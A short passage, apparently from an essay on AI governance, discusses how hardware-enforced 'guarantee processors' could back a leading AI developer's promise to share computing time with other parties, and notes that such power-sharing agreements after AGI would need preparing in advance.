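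A promise to give therefore works best when it covers things the chips themselves can supply. A leader could promise recipients 5% of its computing time, and the guarantee processors could in principle set that time aside and record who used it. The processors could not make a factory ship medicine or a treasury send cash. If the leader allowed resale, recipients could sell the time they didn't need for cash, though exporters usually want to control who ends up using their AI.

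*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate research dramatically. The hardware would also have to be ready by then, along with a way to ensure that the leader installed it on every new chip.
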